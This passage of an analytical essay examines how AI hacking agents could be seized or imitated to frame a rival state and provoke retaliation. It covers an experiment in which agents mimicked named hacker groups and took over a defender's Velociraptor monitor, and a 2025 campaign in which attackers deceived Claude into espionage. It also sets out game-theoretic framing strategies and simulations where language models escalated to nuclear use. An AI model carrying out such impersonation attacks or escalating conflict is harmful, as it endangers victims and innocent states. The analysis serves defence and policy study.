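Suppose a group's profile lists 60 techniques, and an agent uses 25, of which 18 are on the list. Its precision is 18/25, or 72 per cent, and its recall is 18/60, or 30 per cent. Precision alone can make an imitation seem closer than it is, because an agent that used only one common technique from the list would score 100 per cent.

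On the company network, precision ranged from 55 per cent for Lazarus (21 of 38 techniques) to 80 per cent for APT29 (33 of 41). APT44 scored 60 per cent, APT41 64 per cent and APT28 71 per cent. Across all 20 runs, however, the agents used only between 4 and 34 per cent of the documented techniques that could have worked on those networks.

The experiment by Balassone and colleagues doesn't support their argument that the imitations were good enough for someone to mistake them for the real groups. The agents' instructions came from the same profiles that the researchers scored them against, so the agents were told in advance what would count as a match. No human analyst studied the attacks blind and tried to name the attacker. The researchers also calculated precision by comparing each group's runs only with that group's own profile. Scanning a network and guessing passwords count as matches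 for Lazarus, but they are in the other four profiles too, so a fairly high score may partly mean that the attack was ordinary. Opus 4.6 drafted the reports of what its own agents had done, though a person checked them against the logs.

Seven of the eleven authors work for Alias Robotics, which supplies security AI to governments and made the smaller defending model. That is a reason to be cautious about the title's claim of a "collapse" in attribution based on hackers' techniques. But the paper acknowledges that none of the agents wrote custom malware, encrypted the channel it used to control hacked machines, or tried to frustrate forensic work. Custom malware gives analysts some of their best clues, as the Olympics case showed.

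The paper also claims that the agents imitated particular groups faithfully and that they all ended up looking alike, which can both be true at different stages of an attack. Every run began with the same scanning and password guessing. In eight of the ten company runs, the agents took over Velociraptor, the defender's own monitoring program, and used it to send commands, a technique that no group's profile mentions. Balassone and colleagues found differences only later. For example, the APT28 agent logged in with scrambled passwords it had stolen, while the APT41 agent tampered with login software to capture new ones. On the military network, where the agents never got that far, they left hardly anything distinctive.

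A catalyst has to imitate one owner's agent faithfully, because it wants the victim to blame that owner. If all attacks by AI agents look alike, the victim learns only that an AI agent attacked it, and has to rely on motive and old suspicions to decide who ordered the attack. That might be enough for Norland to blame Sudland during a crisis, but at other times Norland would more likely be unsure.

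It isn't clear how far the results apply to other agents, since every attacker ran on the same model and harness. An early check with another harness gave similar precision for APT28 and APT29, but Balassone and colleagues have left fuller replication for later. The results also matter much less for a seized copy of an agent, which already has its owner's habits, than for an impersonated agent.

### What the company hosting a model can see

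An attacker who uses a hosted model leaves records with the model's provider, however well the agent disguises its habits. The provider can usually see the customer's account, payment method, connection addresses and typed instructions. These records can help investigators identify the model, the account and whoever ordered the attack.

The 2025 espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude is the best example of tracing such an attack. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) credits the investigation to a team that looks into misuse of the company's models. According to *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the attackers had told Claude that they worked for a security firm and were testing defences. Their targets included technology companies, banks,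 chemical manufacturers and government agencies. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that Anthropic had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack* reports that Anthropic banned the accounts, told the affected organisations and shared its findings with governments.

A victim that had identified only the model would have traced the attack to an American company, but that company's records pointed to China. Such investigations have since become routine, and the catalogue entry for Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report lists 37 labels for groups that Anthropic tracks.

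Provider records can trace an account only to whoever opened it, who may be a reseller or the victim of a theft. Attackers write the instructions and can lie in them, as the operators in 2025 did about who they were. A catalyst could also write its instructions in the owner's language and mention the owner's officials. The records are useful only if the provider searches them, and the evidence of Claude's intrusion in April 2026 was in Anthropic's files for about three months before anyone looked for it. A government accused on the basis of a foreign company's private records also has little reason to accept them.

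A catalyst would be foolish to rent the model for an impersonation. If Westmark paid an American company for an agent and told the agent to behave like Sudland's, the company would have a written record of the plan to frame Sudland, linked to a customer account.

A seized copy leaves no records with the provider, because it takes its instructions from Westmark and needs no account. Sudland hosts its own military model, so the provider is also the suspect. Its records from the night of the blackout would show no attack, but they could not clear Sudland, which might have run the agent on separate, secret machines. Norland would have traces and patterns of behavior that point to Sudland, and rented computers in uninvolved countries. The records of who gave the order would be in Westmark, which Norland may have had no reason to watch.

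## When to retaliate if the attacker's identity is uncertain

Norland has to decide whether to strike Sudland before it can know who ordered the blackout. In *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) used game theory to study how sure a victim should be before it retaliates, and how the countries that might attack it would respond. They wrote about human hackers, but their reasoning also applies to AI agents, because it depends only on the evidence an attack leaves and on what each side stands to gain or lose.

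### The victim's rule

The model has one victim and several possible attackers. At most one of them gets an opportunity to attack, for example by finding a flaw in the victim's network, and decides whether to take it. The victim never sees who attacked, only evidence such as the systems the intruder targeted, the servers it used and the style of its code. The victim can then retaliate against one suspect, several or none.

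Baliga and colleagues distinguish three errors a victim can make. In a false alarm, the victim sees an attack that never happened. In 2018 America's Democratic Party reported an apparent Russian attempt to hack its voter database, but the intruders were testers hired by the party's Michigan branch. In a detection failure, the victim misses a real attack. The Stuxnet worm damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges for more than a year while Iran blamed faulty parts, incompetence or domestic sabotage. In misidentification, the victim blames the wrong attacker, which is the error a catalyst tries to cause.

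An attacker gains x from attacking and loses 1 if the victim retaliates against it. It attacks if x is larger than the amount by which attacking raises its chance of suffering retaliation. The victim loses K if it is attacked. It gains y by retaliating, which could stop an ongoing attack, discourage the next one or satisfy public anger, but it loses 1 if it hits an innocent party. Each attacker knows its own x and the victim knows its own y, but the others can only guess these values.

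Let β be the probability that a suspect is guilty, given the evidence. The expected penalty for retaliating against that suspect is then 1 − β, so the victim retaliates when

y > 1 − β

The victim retaliates only if β exceeds its retaliation threshold, 1 − y. If y is 0.2, the victim must be more than 80 per cent sure of the attacker's identity.

The damage K drops out of the rule because retaliation can't undo it. But a catalyst may still be able to lower the threshold by doing more harm, since deaths make the public angrier and so raise y. If the deaths in Norland's hospitals raised y from 0.2 to 0.3, Norland would need to be only 70 per cent sure.

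To find β for suspect i, the victim combines the evidence with what it already believed about every suspect:

βᵢ = γpᵢπᵢ / [nπ₀ + γ Σⱼ pⱼ(πⱼ − π₀)]

Here n is the number of possible attackers, γ is the chance that one of them gets an opportunity, and pⱼ is the chance that attacker j would take it. The chance that an attack by j would leave this particular evidence is πⱼ, and π₀ is the chance that the same evidence would appear without any attack. The top of the fraction measures how likely it was that i would attack and leave this evidence. The bottom measures how likely the evidence was to appear at all. If there are no false alarms, π₀ is zero and the formula shrinks to

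βᵢ = pᵢπᵢ / Σⱼ pⱼπⱼ

Two governments with identical forensic reports can therefore reach different verdicts if they started with different opinions of the suspect. Better forensics change only the π terms. A catalyst can also exploit the p terms by attacking when the victim already thinks its rival is likely to attack.

### How one aggressor encourages the others

Suppose one attacker becomes more aggressive. After the next attack, the victim suspects that attacker more and everyone else less. The others can attack with less risk of retaliation, so they attack more often too, although none of them cares what happens to the first. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, describe the victim as having a finite supply of suspicion, which the most aggressive attacker uses up.

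This doesn't escalate without limit, because suspicion depends on how the attackers compare with one another. If all of them double their attack rates, each is at least as suspect as before and faces at least as much retaliation. Baliga and colleagues prove that the model always settles at a single set of attack rates. They also warn against concentrating on the most notorious offenders, as the Pentagon's 2018 cyber strategy did with China and Russia, because a less active country can then attack while suspicion falls on the notorious ones.

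Better detection can make things worse. In an invented example from the same paper, Israel or Saudi Arabia may attack Iran, which retaliates against a country only if it is more than 75 per cent sure of that country's guilt. At first, Iran misses a third of each country's attacks. The other two thirds of Israeli attacks look Israeli. Another third of Saudi attacks also look Israeli, and the remaining third are unmistakably Saudi.

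Israel takes four out of five opportunities to attack, and Saudi Arabia takes half of its own. When an attack looks Israeli, Iran can be 76 per cent sure that Israel is responsible, which is just enough for it to retaliate. Iran also retaliates when an attack is unmistakably Saudi. The threat of retaliation keeps Israel and Saudi Arabia from attacking when they have little to gain.

Then Iran's sensors improve and it detects every Israeli attack, but the ones it used to miss now look Saudi. If the attack rates stayed the same, Iran could be only 38 per cent sure of Saudi guilt after a Saudi-looking attack, so it stops retaliating against Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia responds by attacking at every opportunity. Some Saudi attacks look Israeli, so Iran's confidence in Israeli guilt after an Israeli-looking attack falls to 62 per cent, and it stops retaliating against Israel as well. Israel then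 also attacks at every opportunity. Iran now detects more attacks than before, but it also suffers more and retaliates against none of them.

Iran would have been better off not noticing the extra attacks. Acemoglu and Wolitzky explain that the real attacker escapes whether the victim misses an attack or blames the wrong party, but blaming the wrong party also makes the victim hesitate the next time the evidence points to that party. A country that uses AI to catch many more intrusions could face the same problem if it can't also tell whose agents carried them out.

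Looking for conclusive evidence can also encourage attacks. Baliga and colleagues imagine American analysts discovering a snippet of code that only North Korean hackers use. Finding the snippet in an attack proves North Korea was responsible, but an attack from North Korean servers without it now looks more like a false alarm. In their numerical example, the United States becomes half as likely to retaliate when the snippet is missing, and North Korea's attack rate rises from a quarter to a third.

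Reducing false alarms, by contrast, always strengthens deterrence in the model, and so does detecting more attacks if the victim can also trace them to the right attacker.

### An imitator that wants to hide and one that wants a war

Baliga and colleagues also consider an attacker that can pose as another. They find that, other things being equal, the impostor prefers to imitate a party that attacks often, whose attacks are easy to detect and identify, and whose methods are easy to copy. When evidence points to such a party, the victim has little reason to suspect anyone else. Russian hackers have disguised themselves as North Korean and Iranian hackers, which fits this pattern. A copy of Sudland's agent would also fit, because Norland's analysts know that agent well.

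The imitator in this model chooses its disguise only to minimize the chance of retaliation against itself, and gains nothing if the victim punishes somebody else, whereas a catalyst wants the victim to punish the agent's owner. Baliga and colleagues did not model that motive, so the consequences described here extend their reasoning and are not results they proved.

A catalyst therefore needs a conspicuous attack and needs β for one particular owner to rise above the threshold. That owner must also be strong enough to fight back, so the catalyst may pass over the easiest party to imitate if punishing that party would not start a war.

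Catalytic attacks also change the value of a reputation for retaliating. In the original model, a victim that retaliates more readily suffers fewer attacks from everyone, because every attacker fears punishment. But a catalyst wants the victim to retaliate against the agent's owner. If Norland lowers its threshold for retaliating, it deters Sudland but becomes a better target for Westmark. Norland can't solve both problems by changing its threshold, so it would need evidence that distinguishes Sudland's attacks from Westmark's.

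The owner's aggressiveness helps a catalyst even more than it helps a hacker who only wants to stay hidden. If Sudland attacks Norland more often, Norland is less likely to blame Westmark for Westmark's attack and more likely to punish Sudland for it. But when Westmark attacks more often, Norland suspects Sudland less, which gives Sudland more freedom to attack.

### A worked example

Suppose that Norland has only two suspects, Sudland and Westmark, and knows that the attack was real. Let a be the chance that Sudland attacks in a given month and c the chance that Westmark does. An attack by Sudland bears the marks of Sudland's agent with probability s, and an attack by Westmark bears them with probability m. If Norland finds the marks, the probability that Sudland is guilty is

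β = as / (as + cm)

This is Baliga and colleagues' formula for a case with two attackers and no false alarms. The numbers below are invented. Suppose s is 0.8, because Sudland sometimes disguises its own attacks, and m is 0.5, because Westmark's imitation fails half the time. Norland then retaliates if β is above 0.8.

| Situation | a | c | β | Does Norland retaliate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis, imitation rare | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.94 | Yes |
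| Calm | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.24 | No |
| Crisis, imitation common | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.76 | No |

The marks are equally good in all three cases. In a calm month, Norland should still think Westmark is the more likely culprit, because Sudland has so little reason to attack. In a crisis, the same marks make Sudland look almost certainly guilty, so Westmark does best to wait for a crisis.

But Norland can also work out that Westmark would wait for a crisis. Suppose Westmark's chance of attacking averages 1 per cent a month, crises take up one month in five, and Westmark saves all its attacks for crises. Then c is 0.05 in a crisis month and zero in a calm one, and β in a crisis is 0.76. A victim that understands the catalyst's timing will therefore be more suspicious of an attack during a crisis.

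Imitation stops working if it becomes too common. At a threshold of 0.8, Norland retaliates only if cm is less than a quarter of as, which in the crisis requires c to be below 0.04. If forged evidence became so common that nobody trusted it, a hacker who wants to hide would benefit, but a catalyst could no longer use it to provoke retaliation.

Norland, however, acts on its own estimate of c, which may be wrong. If imitation is common and the true value is 0.05, but Norland still thinks it is 0.01, Norland will calculate a 94 per cent probability that Sudland is responsible when the correct figure is 76 per cent. It will expect to hit an innocent Sudland after about one in seventeen such attacks, but will actually do so after about one in four. Framing therefore works best on a victim that underestimates how common imitation is. A government whose analysts have never seen a stolen agent may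 well make this mistake.

Norland can make a similar mistake about s. If Sudland is careful, it won't leave its own marks on a covert attack. Suppose only one in ten of Sudland's attacks would bear them. In the crisis with rare imitation, β then falls from 94 per cent to 67 per cent, and Norland should not retaliate. Norland's analysts need to ask how likely Sudland was to leave this evidence, as well as how closely the evidence resembles Sudland's agent.

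### The false plea of theft

If everyone knows that imitation is easy, the owner can attack with its own agent and say that somebody stole it. In the crisis with common imitation, Norland is 76 per cent sure that Sudland is guilty but does nothing, so Sudland escapes punishment in the roughly three out of four such cases where it is guilty.

Baliga and colleagues write that states can dodge blame by "pretending to be the victim of mimicry", and they give China as an example. In 2009 researchers uncovered GhostNet, a spying operation that had infiltrated government and commercial computers around the world from inside China. The Chinese government was an obvious suspect, but the researchers also considered that another state might have worked from Chinese territory to mislead them. The paper quotes the security writers P. W. Singer and Allan Friedman, who point out that others are tempted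 to misuse Chinese computers because of China's reputation, and that the same logic "enables Chinese actors to deny responsibility".

Baliga and colleagues think worry about false flags was a key reason America was reluctant to retaliate for attacks like GhostNet. They may well be right, but GhostNet was espionage, which seldom provokes heavy retaliation anyway.

An owner's claim that its agent was captured or impersonated becomes less believable if the owner relies on it too often. In the crisis with common imitation, Sudland could raise its monthly chance of attacking from 0.10 to 0.125 before Norland became 80 per cent confident that Sudland was responsible. In the calm case, Sudland could raise it from 0.002 to 0.025, a more than twelvefold increase. The claim is therefore more useful to an owner with a peaceful reputation than to one that everybody already suspects.

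A guilty Sudland would also claim that its agent was stolen, so the claim helps an innocent Sudland only if it can add something that a guilty one couldn't. Norland could also look for actions that a catalyst would be unlikely to take, such as using secret information that only Sudland wanted. If Norland treats every claim of theft as a confession, it discourages false claims but also gives honest owners a reason to keep quiet about real thefts.

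### Announced rules and smaller responses

A victim can try to deter attacks by announcing in advance when it will retaliate. Baliga and colleagues find that this helps, but the best rule doesn't make retaliation more likely in every case. In one example, the evidence can be clear or weak, and a victim that decides after the attack retaliates half the time in either case. A victim that can commit to a rule beforehand retaliates three quarters of the time after clear evidence and never after weak evidence. Since the threat deters many real attacks, a larger share of the remaining weak signals are false alarms.

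Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022), in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, studied a victim that can advertise its ability to retaliate but can only imperfectly identify its attacker. In some outcomes of their model, advertising deters the attacker, but in another the victim gains by luring the attacker into attacking more.

A catalyst can learn from an announced retaliation rule which evidence to forge, a drawback that neither model covers. Richard Clarke and Robert Knake proposed holding governments responsible for any cyberattack launched from their territory. Baliga and colleagues object that the location of a server is weak evidence and that the rule would raise the risk of punishing the innocent. The rule would also make Westmark's job much easier, because it could hack one computer in Sudland and wouldn't need Sudland's agent. If Norland is going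 to promise retaliation, it should tie the promise to evidence that is hard to copy even with a seized or hijacked agent.

Norland could also choose a smaller response. Baliga and colleagues extend their model to weapons with different benefits and different costs of error. If z is the cost of using a weapon on an innocent party, its expected value is

y − (1 − β)z

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a missile strike has y = 0.2 and z = 1, while a cyberattack on Sudland's military has y = 0.1 and z = 0.25. Norland would consider the missile strike worthwhile only if it were more than 80 per cent sure, but the cyberattack worthwhile above 60 per cent. It would choose the missiles at 94 per cent and the cyberattack at 76 per cent.

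In the original model, adding a weaker weapon can undermine deterrence, because a victim unsure who attacked it may retaliate with that weapon instead of the stronger one. Against a catalyst, the weaker weapon limits the harm from a mistake but makes some mistaken retaliation more likely. Westmark may find it easier to provoke a cyberattack than a missile strike, but Westmark then depends on Sudland to escalate.

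Sudland may not know whom to blame for the response either. Baliga and colleagues suggest, as an idea for later work, that such confusion could limit escalation, because a country that suffers mistaken retaliation may not hit back if it can't tell who carried it out. This might protect Norland if it retaliated secretly through hacked computers, but it wouldn't after an air strike on a data centre.

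Even if Sudland knows who struck it, it may not know why. Acemoglu and Wolitzky separate misperception, where one side misreads the other's action, from misunderstanding, where a side doesn't know what its rival believes it saw. They analyse two players who both prefer peace, though neither is sure the other does. The first acts peacefully, but the second mistakes this for aggression and responds aggressively. The first knows that such mistakes happen, but the hostile response still makes it more suspicious. If it becomes suspicious enough, it acts aggressively from then on, so one mistake leads to lasting conflict.

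In their model the mistake is random, but a catalyst could cause it deliberately. Sudland would then see Norland attack without having seen the forged evidence that prompted it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find in related models that errors are much less dangerous when both sides can see them. If Norland showed Sudland its evidence before striking, Sudland would at least know what Norland thought had happened.

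### Provocation without a disguise

A third party may be able to increase the risk of conflict even if nobody is mistaken about its identity. In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2012) studied extremists who can only send a public message. Their examples include Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in Jerusalem in September 2000, which helped spark the second Palestinian uprising. They also discuss the attacks on India's parliament in 2001 and on Mumbai in 2008, which they attribute to militants sponsored by Pakistan's intelligence service. After the Mumbai attack, Indian officials distinguished between that service and Pakistan's civilian government, but tension between the countries still rose.

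In the model, the leaders of two countries each choose to be hawkish or dovish. Being hawkish costs a leader k, which the other leader doesn't know. A hawkish leader gains μ if the rival is dovish, and a dovish leader loses d if the rival is hawkish. If p is the chance that the rival will be hawkish, a leader does better to be hawkish when

k < μ + (d − μ)p

When d is larger than μ, the right-hand side rises with p. Fear of a hawkish rival then makes each leader more hawkish, as in an arms race.

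Suppose the first country also has a provocateur who knows its leader well and wants the leader to be hawkish and the rival to be dovish. If the leader is firmly hawkish or firmly dovish, a provocation would only alarm the rival, so the provocateur acts only when the leader is wavering. The rival understands this, expects the wavering leader to turn hawkish, and becomes hawkish itself. The leader expects this response and turns hawkish out of fear.

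If the provocateur stays silent, the rival learns that the leader isn't a waverer, someone who would have stayed peaceful had there been no provocateur. The remaining possibilities are worse for the rival, so it becomes more hawkish than it would have been without a provocateur. Baliga and Sjöström compare this to the dog that did not bark in the Sherlock Holmes story. Both leaders end up worse off whether or not the provocateur speaks.

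The two leaders would like to ignore the message, but each has trouble trusting the other to do so. Even a leader who plans to attack benefits from calming the rival, so an appeal for calm doesn't show that the sender has peaceful intentions. A leader who ignores a provocation may also look weak at home.

Provocation fails if toughness on one side makes the other back down. The provocateur could then make the rival more hawkish only by making its own country's leader more dovish, which is the opposite of what it wants. Baliga and Sjöström cite the run-up to the First World War as an example of a spiral of fear, and the run-up to the Second as a case where a lack of deterrence encouraged Hitler. Westmark would need to know which kind of rivalry Norland and Sudland had.

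A provocateur who doesn't know what the leader is thinking is more likely to benefit from provocation when tensions are already high. In calmer times, provocation may make the rival hawkish while the leader stays dovish. Westmark would therefore have reason to wait for a crisis even without a disguise.

Baliga and Sjöström note that a provocateur gains extra influence if others can't distinguish its actions from those of the country's top leaders. They cite Daniel Ellsberg's account of American naval patrols in the Gulf of Tonkin in January 1965, which had orders to provoke a North Vietnamese attack. The North Vietnamese probably couldn't tell whether Washington's top officials had approved the patrols. A hijacked military agent would create the same doubt, since Norland would see Sudland's own machines carrying out the attack.

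A pure catalyst differs from this provocateur only in wanting both sides to be hawkish all the time. It would therefore send the alarming message whatever it knew, so the message would carry no information. Baliga and Sjöström prove that when each leader's fear increases the other's, both ignore a pacifist who wants them to be dovish. By the same logic, rational leaders should ignore a catalyst that can only send messages. But an actual attack uses up resources, so a catalyst might save it for moments when a leader is wavering, and the attack would then be informative again.

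### Provocateurs in the laboratory

People don't always ignore messages that carry no information. Evdokimov and Garfagnini tested a version of this game on 200 participants at a university in Mexico City (*Third-party manipulation of conflict*, 2017). Two players each chose between a hawkish and a dovish action, labelled A and B in the instructions. If both were dovish, each earned 95 points. A dovish player facing a hawkish one earned 10. A hawkish player earned 95 points against another hawk or 105 against a dove, minus a random amount between 0 and 95 that only that player knew.

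With these payoffs, the formula above implies that being hawkish is worthwhile when the cost is below 10 + 75p. Theory predicts that players will be hawkish when their cost is below 47.5, which happens half the time.

Some groups had only the two players, while others had a third participant who could see the first player's cost and send both players a public message, A or B. This participant was either a peacemaker, who earned most when both players were dovish, or a provocateur, who earned most when the first player was hawkish and the second dovish. Everybody knew what the third participant wanted. After a practice round, each group played twelve paid rounds, with new partners and roles each time. These rounds made up the first half of the experiment, and most of the comparisons come from them.

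The provocateurs sent the hawkish message about half the time. The theory predicts that they would send it about 11 per cent of the time, and only when the first player was likely to be wavering. Their choice had no clear connection with the first player's cost. The peacemakers sent it 9 per cent of the time, although the theory predicts that they would never send it.

The players still reacted to the messages. Without a third participant, they chose the hawkish action 36 per cent of the time, allowing for differences in their costs. This rose to 46 per cent after a hawkish message from a provocateur and fell to 23 per cent after a dovish one. After a dovish message from a peacemaker it was 15 per cent, but the difference between the two senders could be due to chance. Players seem to have paid more attention to the message than to the sender's motives.

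Evdokimov and Garfagnini explain this with Schelling's idea that a public suggestion, even a biased one, can give people something to coordinate on when each person's best choice depends on what the other will do. A player who thinks the other will follow a hawkish message has a reason to follow it too. About 79 per cent of the possible costs in the experiment put a player in this position.

Having a provocateur in the group did not increase conflict overall. Players were hawkish in 34 per cent of choices with a provocateur and 36 per cent without one, because the provocateurs sent so many dovish messages. A determined catalyst would send only hawkish messages, but players might then learn to discount them, which the experiment didn't test. Players who had first played twelve paid rounds without a third participant still responded to provocateurs in the second half. They were hawkish in 49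 per cent of choices after a hawkish message and 37 per cent after a dovish one.

The participants were playing for an average of about 14 dollars, and the provocation was a letter on a screen. Governments have more to lose and more people to advise them, so the percentages are little evidence of how often a real provocation would work. The results do give some reason to doubt that exposing a catalyst would make it harmless. If Norland learned that Westmark had staged the blackout, it would have no reason to punish Sudland for it. But Norland and Sudland might already have put their forces on alert, and each would still have to guess what the other was about to do.

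## Whether victims would wait or strike back at once

Models of retaliation assume that the victim weighs its evidence carefully. James Johnson, a lecturer in strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen, doubts that a government in a crisis would do this. He argues that AI makes catalytic nuclear war more plausible, because a third party that can mislead a nuclear-armed government doesn't need a bomb of its own. In his Modern War Institute essay, he attributes the danger to overloaded decision makers, automated command systems and disinformation.

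### Johnson's case for haste

Information now reaches commanders faster than they can check it, and the US Navy has reported being overwhelmed by the data its existing systems collect. Johnson expects leaders in this position to rely on quick, intuitive judgments and take more risks. He notes that during the Cuban missile crisis the United States took seriously a false report of an imminent Soviet attack, despite having an extensive warning system. But too much conflicting information can also make a government hesitate, and Johnson offers little evidence about which reaction is more common.

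Automation makes mistaken retaliation more likely if officers trust their machines too much to question a false alarm before passing it on. Many states run nuclear and conventional forces through the same satellites and communications networks, so Westmark could break into a Norland network that mainly serves the army, and Norland's leaders might conclude that someone was trying to disable their nuclear missiles.

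Disinformation adds false evidence from outside the command system. In 2017 a fake video on Russian social media alleged that an American bomber had accidentally dropped a dummy nuclear bomb on a building in Lithuania. Johnson cites research suggesting that people accept or reject such fakes mainly because of what they already believe. People who already think a rival is hostile may therefore accept a fake that supports that view, even if it is easy to debunk.

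In one of Johnson's fictional scenarios, someone floods the internet with false satellite images of a country's mobile missile launchers on the move, and its rival strikes first because it can't check the images in time. In another, hired hackers feed one state's AI-assisted intelligence system a deepfake of the other state's generals plotting an attack. Johnson acknowledges that the first story could end peacefully if software exposed the images or the accused state reassured its rival privately. The scenarios illustrate how a war might start, but not whether it would, because Johnson decided how each government reacted.

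Johnson (2022), in *AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War*, imagines a faster crisis in which China and the United States each rely on an AI adviser. A Taiwanese patrol boat sinks a Chinese drone vessel at 06:30. Bots, deepfakes and false-flag operations worsen the crisis, and each adviser interprets the other side's precautions as preparations for an attack. By 07:55 the American system is recommending a limited nuclear strike. People approve every step, but afterwards nobody can explain the advice because neither side kept adequate logs. Without such logs, a victim would also struggle to discover that someone had tricked it.

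### Attacks on both rivals

Johnson also describes a "double-sided catalytic attack", in which a third party attacks both rivals and each blames the other. On the same night, Westmark might use a copy of Sudland's agent to black out cities in Norland and an imitation of Norland's agent to black out cities in Sudland. Either government could then start the war, and both would believe they were responding to the other's attack.

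Westmark would need a second disguise, which might not take much more effort than the first. Balassone and colleagues had a single model play five hacking groups by changing its instructions, although it did not have to fool a human analyst.

A double-sided attack also gives both victims a clue that an ordinary false flag does not. Norland knows it didn't attack Sudland. If it learns that Sudland suffered an attack with the marks of Norland's agent, it knows somebody is forging those marks, and the same forger may have attacked Norland.

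In the earlier crisis, Norland was 94 per cent sure of Sudland's guilt, or odds of 16 to 1. Suppose that Westmark, if it is the attacker, hits both countries half the time, and that a guilty Sudland would convincingly stage such an attack on itself 2 per cent of the time. Seeing the damage in Sudland then divides the odds by 25, and Norland's confidence falls to 39 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the clue is worthless if Norland thinks Sudland is lying about the damage. But Westmark's plan now depends on keeping the two governments from sharing what they know until one of them retaliates.

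### What people do in surveys and wargames

The American political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked members of the US public how their country should respond to an attack on a power plant. According to a 2018 briefing by Schneider, the nine versions of the scenario combined different means of attack (cyber, conventional or nuclear) with different kinds of harm, including economic damage and deaths. In a 2019 article, Kreps and Schneider reported that people were considerably more reluctant to escalate after a cyberattack than after a conventional or nuclear attack, even when the harm was the same.

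This works against a catalyst that uses software, because a blackout that kills people may provoke less anger than a bombing that kills as many. However, Kreps and Schneider varied the weapon and the harm, so their experiment doesn't measure how doubt about who attacked affects people's reactions.

The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) reports a similar reluctance among 800 people recruited online. About 52 per cent chose to de-escalate, 30 per cent a minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18 per cent more aggressive options. In a related game, players acting as Beijing tended to wait and gather intelligence. People answering a questionnaire are under much less pressure than a cabinet, but they also have no advisers to restrain them.

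In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) tested people for longer and in groups, using a three-hour wargame with 580 players in 115 teams. They ran it in places including the US Naval War College, Stanford University, Norway and Thailand. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country. In the first scenario, an equally strong neighbour stirred up an uprising in a border region and claimed the territory. In the second, the neighbour invaded and mobilised its nuclear forces.

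The researchers told some teams that they could probably disable the enemy's nuclear command network with a cyberattack. They told others that the enemy could probably do this to them. They told a third group both things and a control group neither.

| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| A cyber weapon only | 41% | 21% |
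| A weapon and a weakness | 38% | 11% |
| A weakness only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

The teams held back from launching, although many strategists had feared that a country with vulnerable command systems would rush to fire its missiles before losing control of them. In the first scenario, about 60 per cent of players with only the vulnerability said it made them more cautious about nuclear weapons, as did 48 per cent in the second. Some doubted that their own weapons would work. One player who wanted to use the arsenal reported being "overruled and impeached" by the rest of the team.

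But some of the game's results were worrying. In the second scenario, 82 per cent of the teams with only the cyber weapon used it, as did 92 per cent of those with both the weapon and the weakness. Over 30 per cent of the teams without a cyber weapon included one in their plans anyway. Many players thought a cyber attack would be less provocative because it was covert. Others combined it with air strikes on the enemy's nuclear forces.

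This confidence could help a catalyst indirectly. If Norland and Sudland have already broken into each other's command networks, an attack by Westmark would look like the next step in a campaign that both know is real, and Sudland couldn't truthfully deny having been in Norland's networks.

The players always knew who their enemy was, and the researchers told them about the weakness before anybody exploited it. The game is therefore good evidence that fear of a cyberattack doesn't automatically make people launch nuclear weapons, but weaker evidence about how they would act after an anonymous attack that killed thousands.

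Evidence from real rivalries has a similar limit. The Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the US government, cites a 2019 Atlantic Council brief finding that cyber operations had tended to give great powers a way out of escalation. According to another Atlantic Council analysis, this holds for day-to-day competition, but there is no evidence for it in military crises. Healey and Jervis (2020) likewise think that in relatively peaceful times cyber operations let governments relieve pressure without killing anyone, but that in a tense period the same operations may spark a war. Someone trying to start a catalytic war would choose a tense period, for which the reassuring evidence is least useful.

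### Language models in simulated crises

Governments already use language models to sort intelligence and draft options, so how cautiously a victim responds may depend partly on the models it uses. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models play the leaders of eight imaginary nations. Each simulation began with a neutral scenario, an invasion or a cyberattack, and the models then chose among 27 actions, from peace talks to nuclear attack, over 14 simulated days (Elbaum and Panter, *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, 2025). All five models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, and none reliably calmed the situation. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that violent and nuclear actions were rare. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, are now very old.

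When Elbaum and Panter repeated the neutral scenario with a small open-weight model from Mistral, making the model's answers less random cut its average escalation score by 48 per cent. Asking it to write down ways of de-escalating before it acted cut the score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear attacks. These results come from only ten runs of each version with one weak model, but they suggest that a victim can make its AI advisers less likely to escalate with a few sentences of instructions. A careless victim, or one whose instructions a catalyst had altered, would not have that protection.

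In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 simulated nuclear crises using GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Two models at a time led rival powers. On each turn, both announced what they intended to do, then secretly chose an action, which could be different. Neither side chose even a minor concession in any of the 329 turns. After one side took a nuclear-level action, such as an alert, a threat or an attack, its opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

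GPT-5.2 was much more aggressive in games with a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in all of them and won six of its eight matches against the other models. In games without a deadline, it rarely used these weapons and lost all four of its matches against the other models. Payne warns that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, which may explain part of the change. If the deadline explains much of the change, a catalyst could make an AI adviser more aggressive by convincing it that its side will soon lose the ability to respond.

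The simulation also included accidents, in which it occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one. At least one accident occurred in 86 per cent of the games. Only the side whose action was changed knew it was an accident; to its rival, the act looked deliberate. Both of GPT-5.2's full-scale nuclear wars began with such an accident, after the model had already chosen extreme actions.

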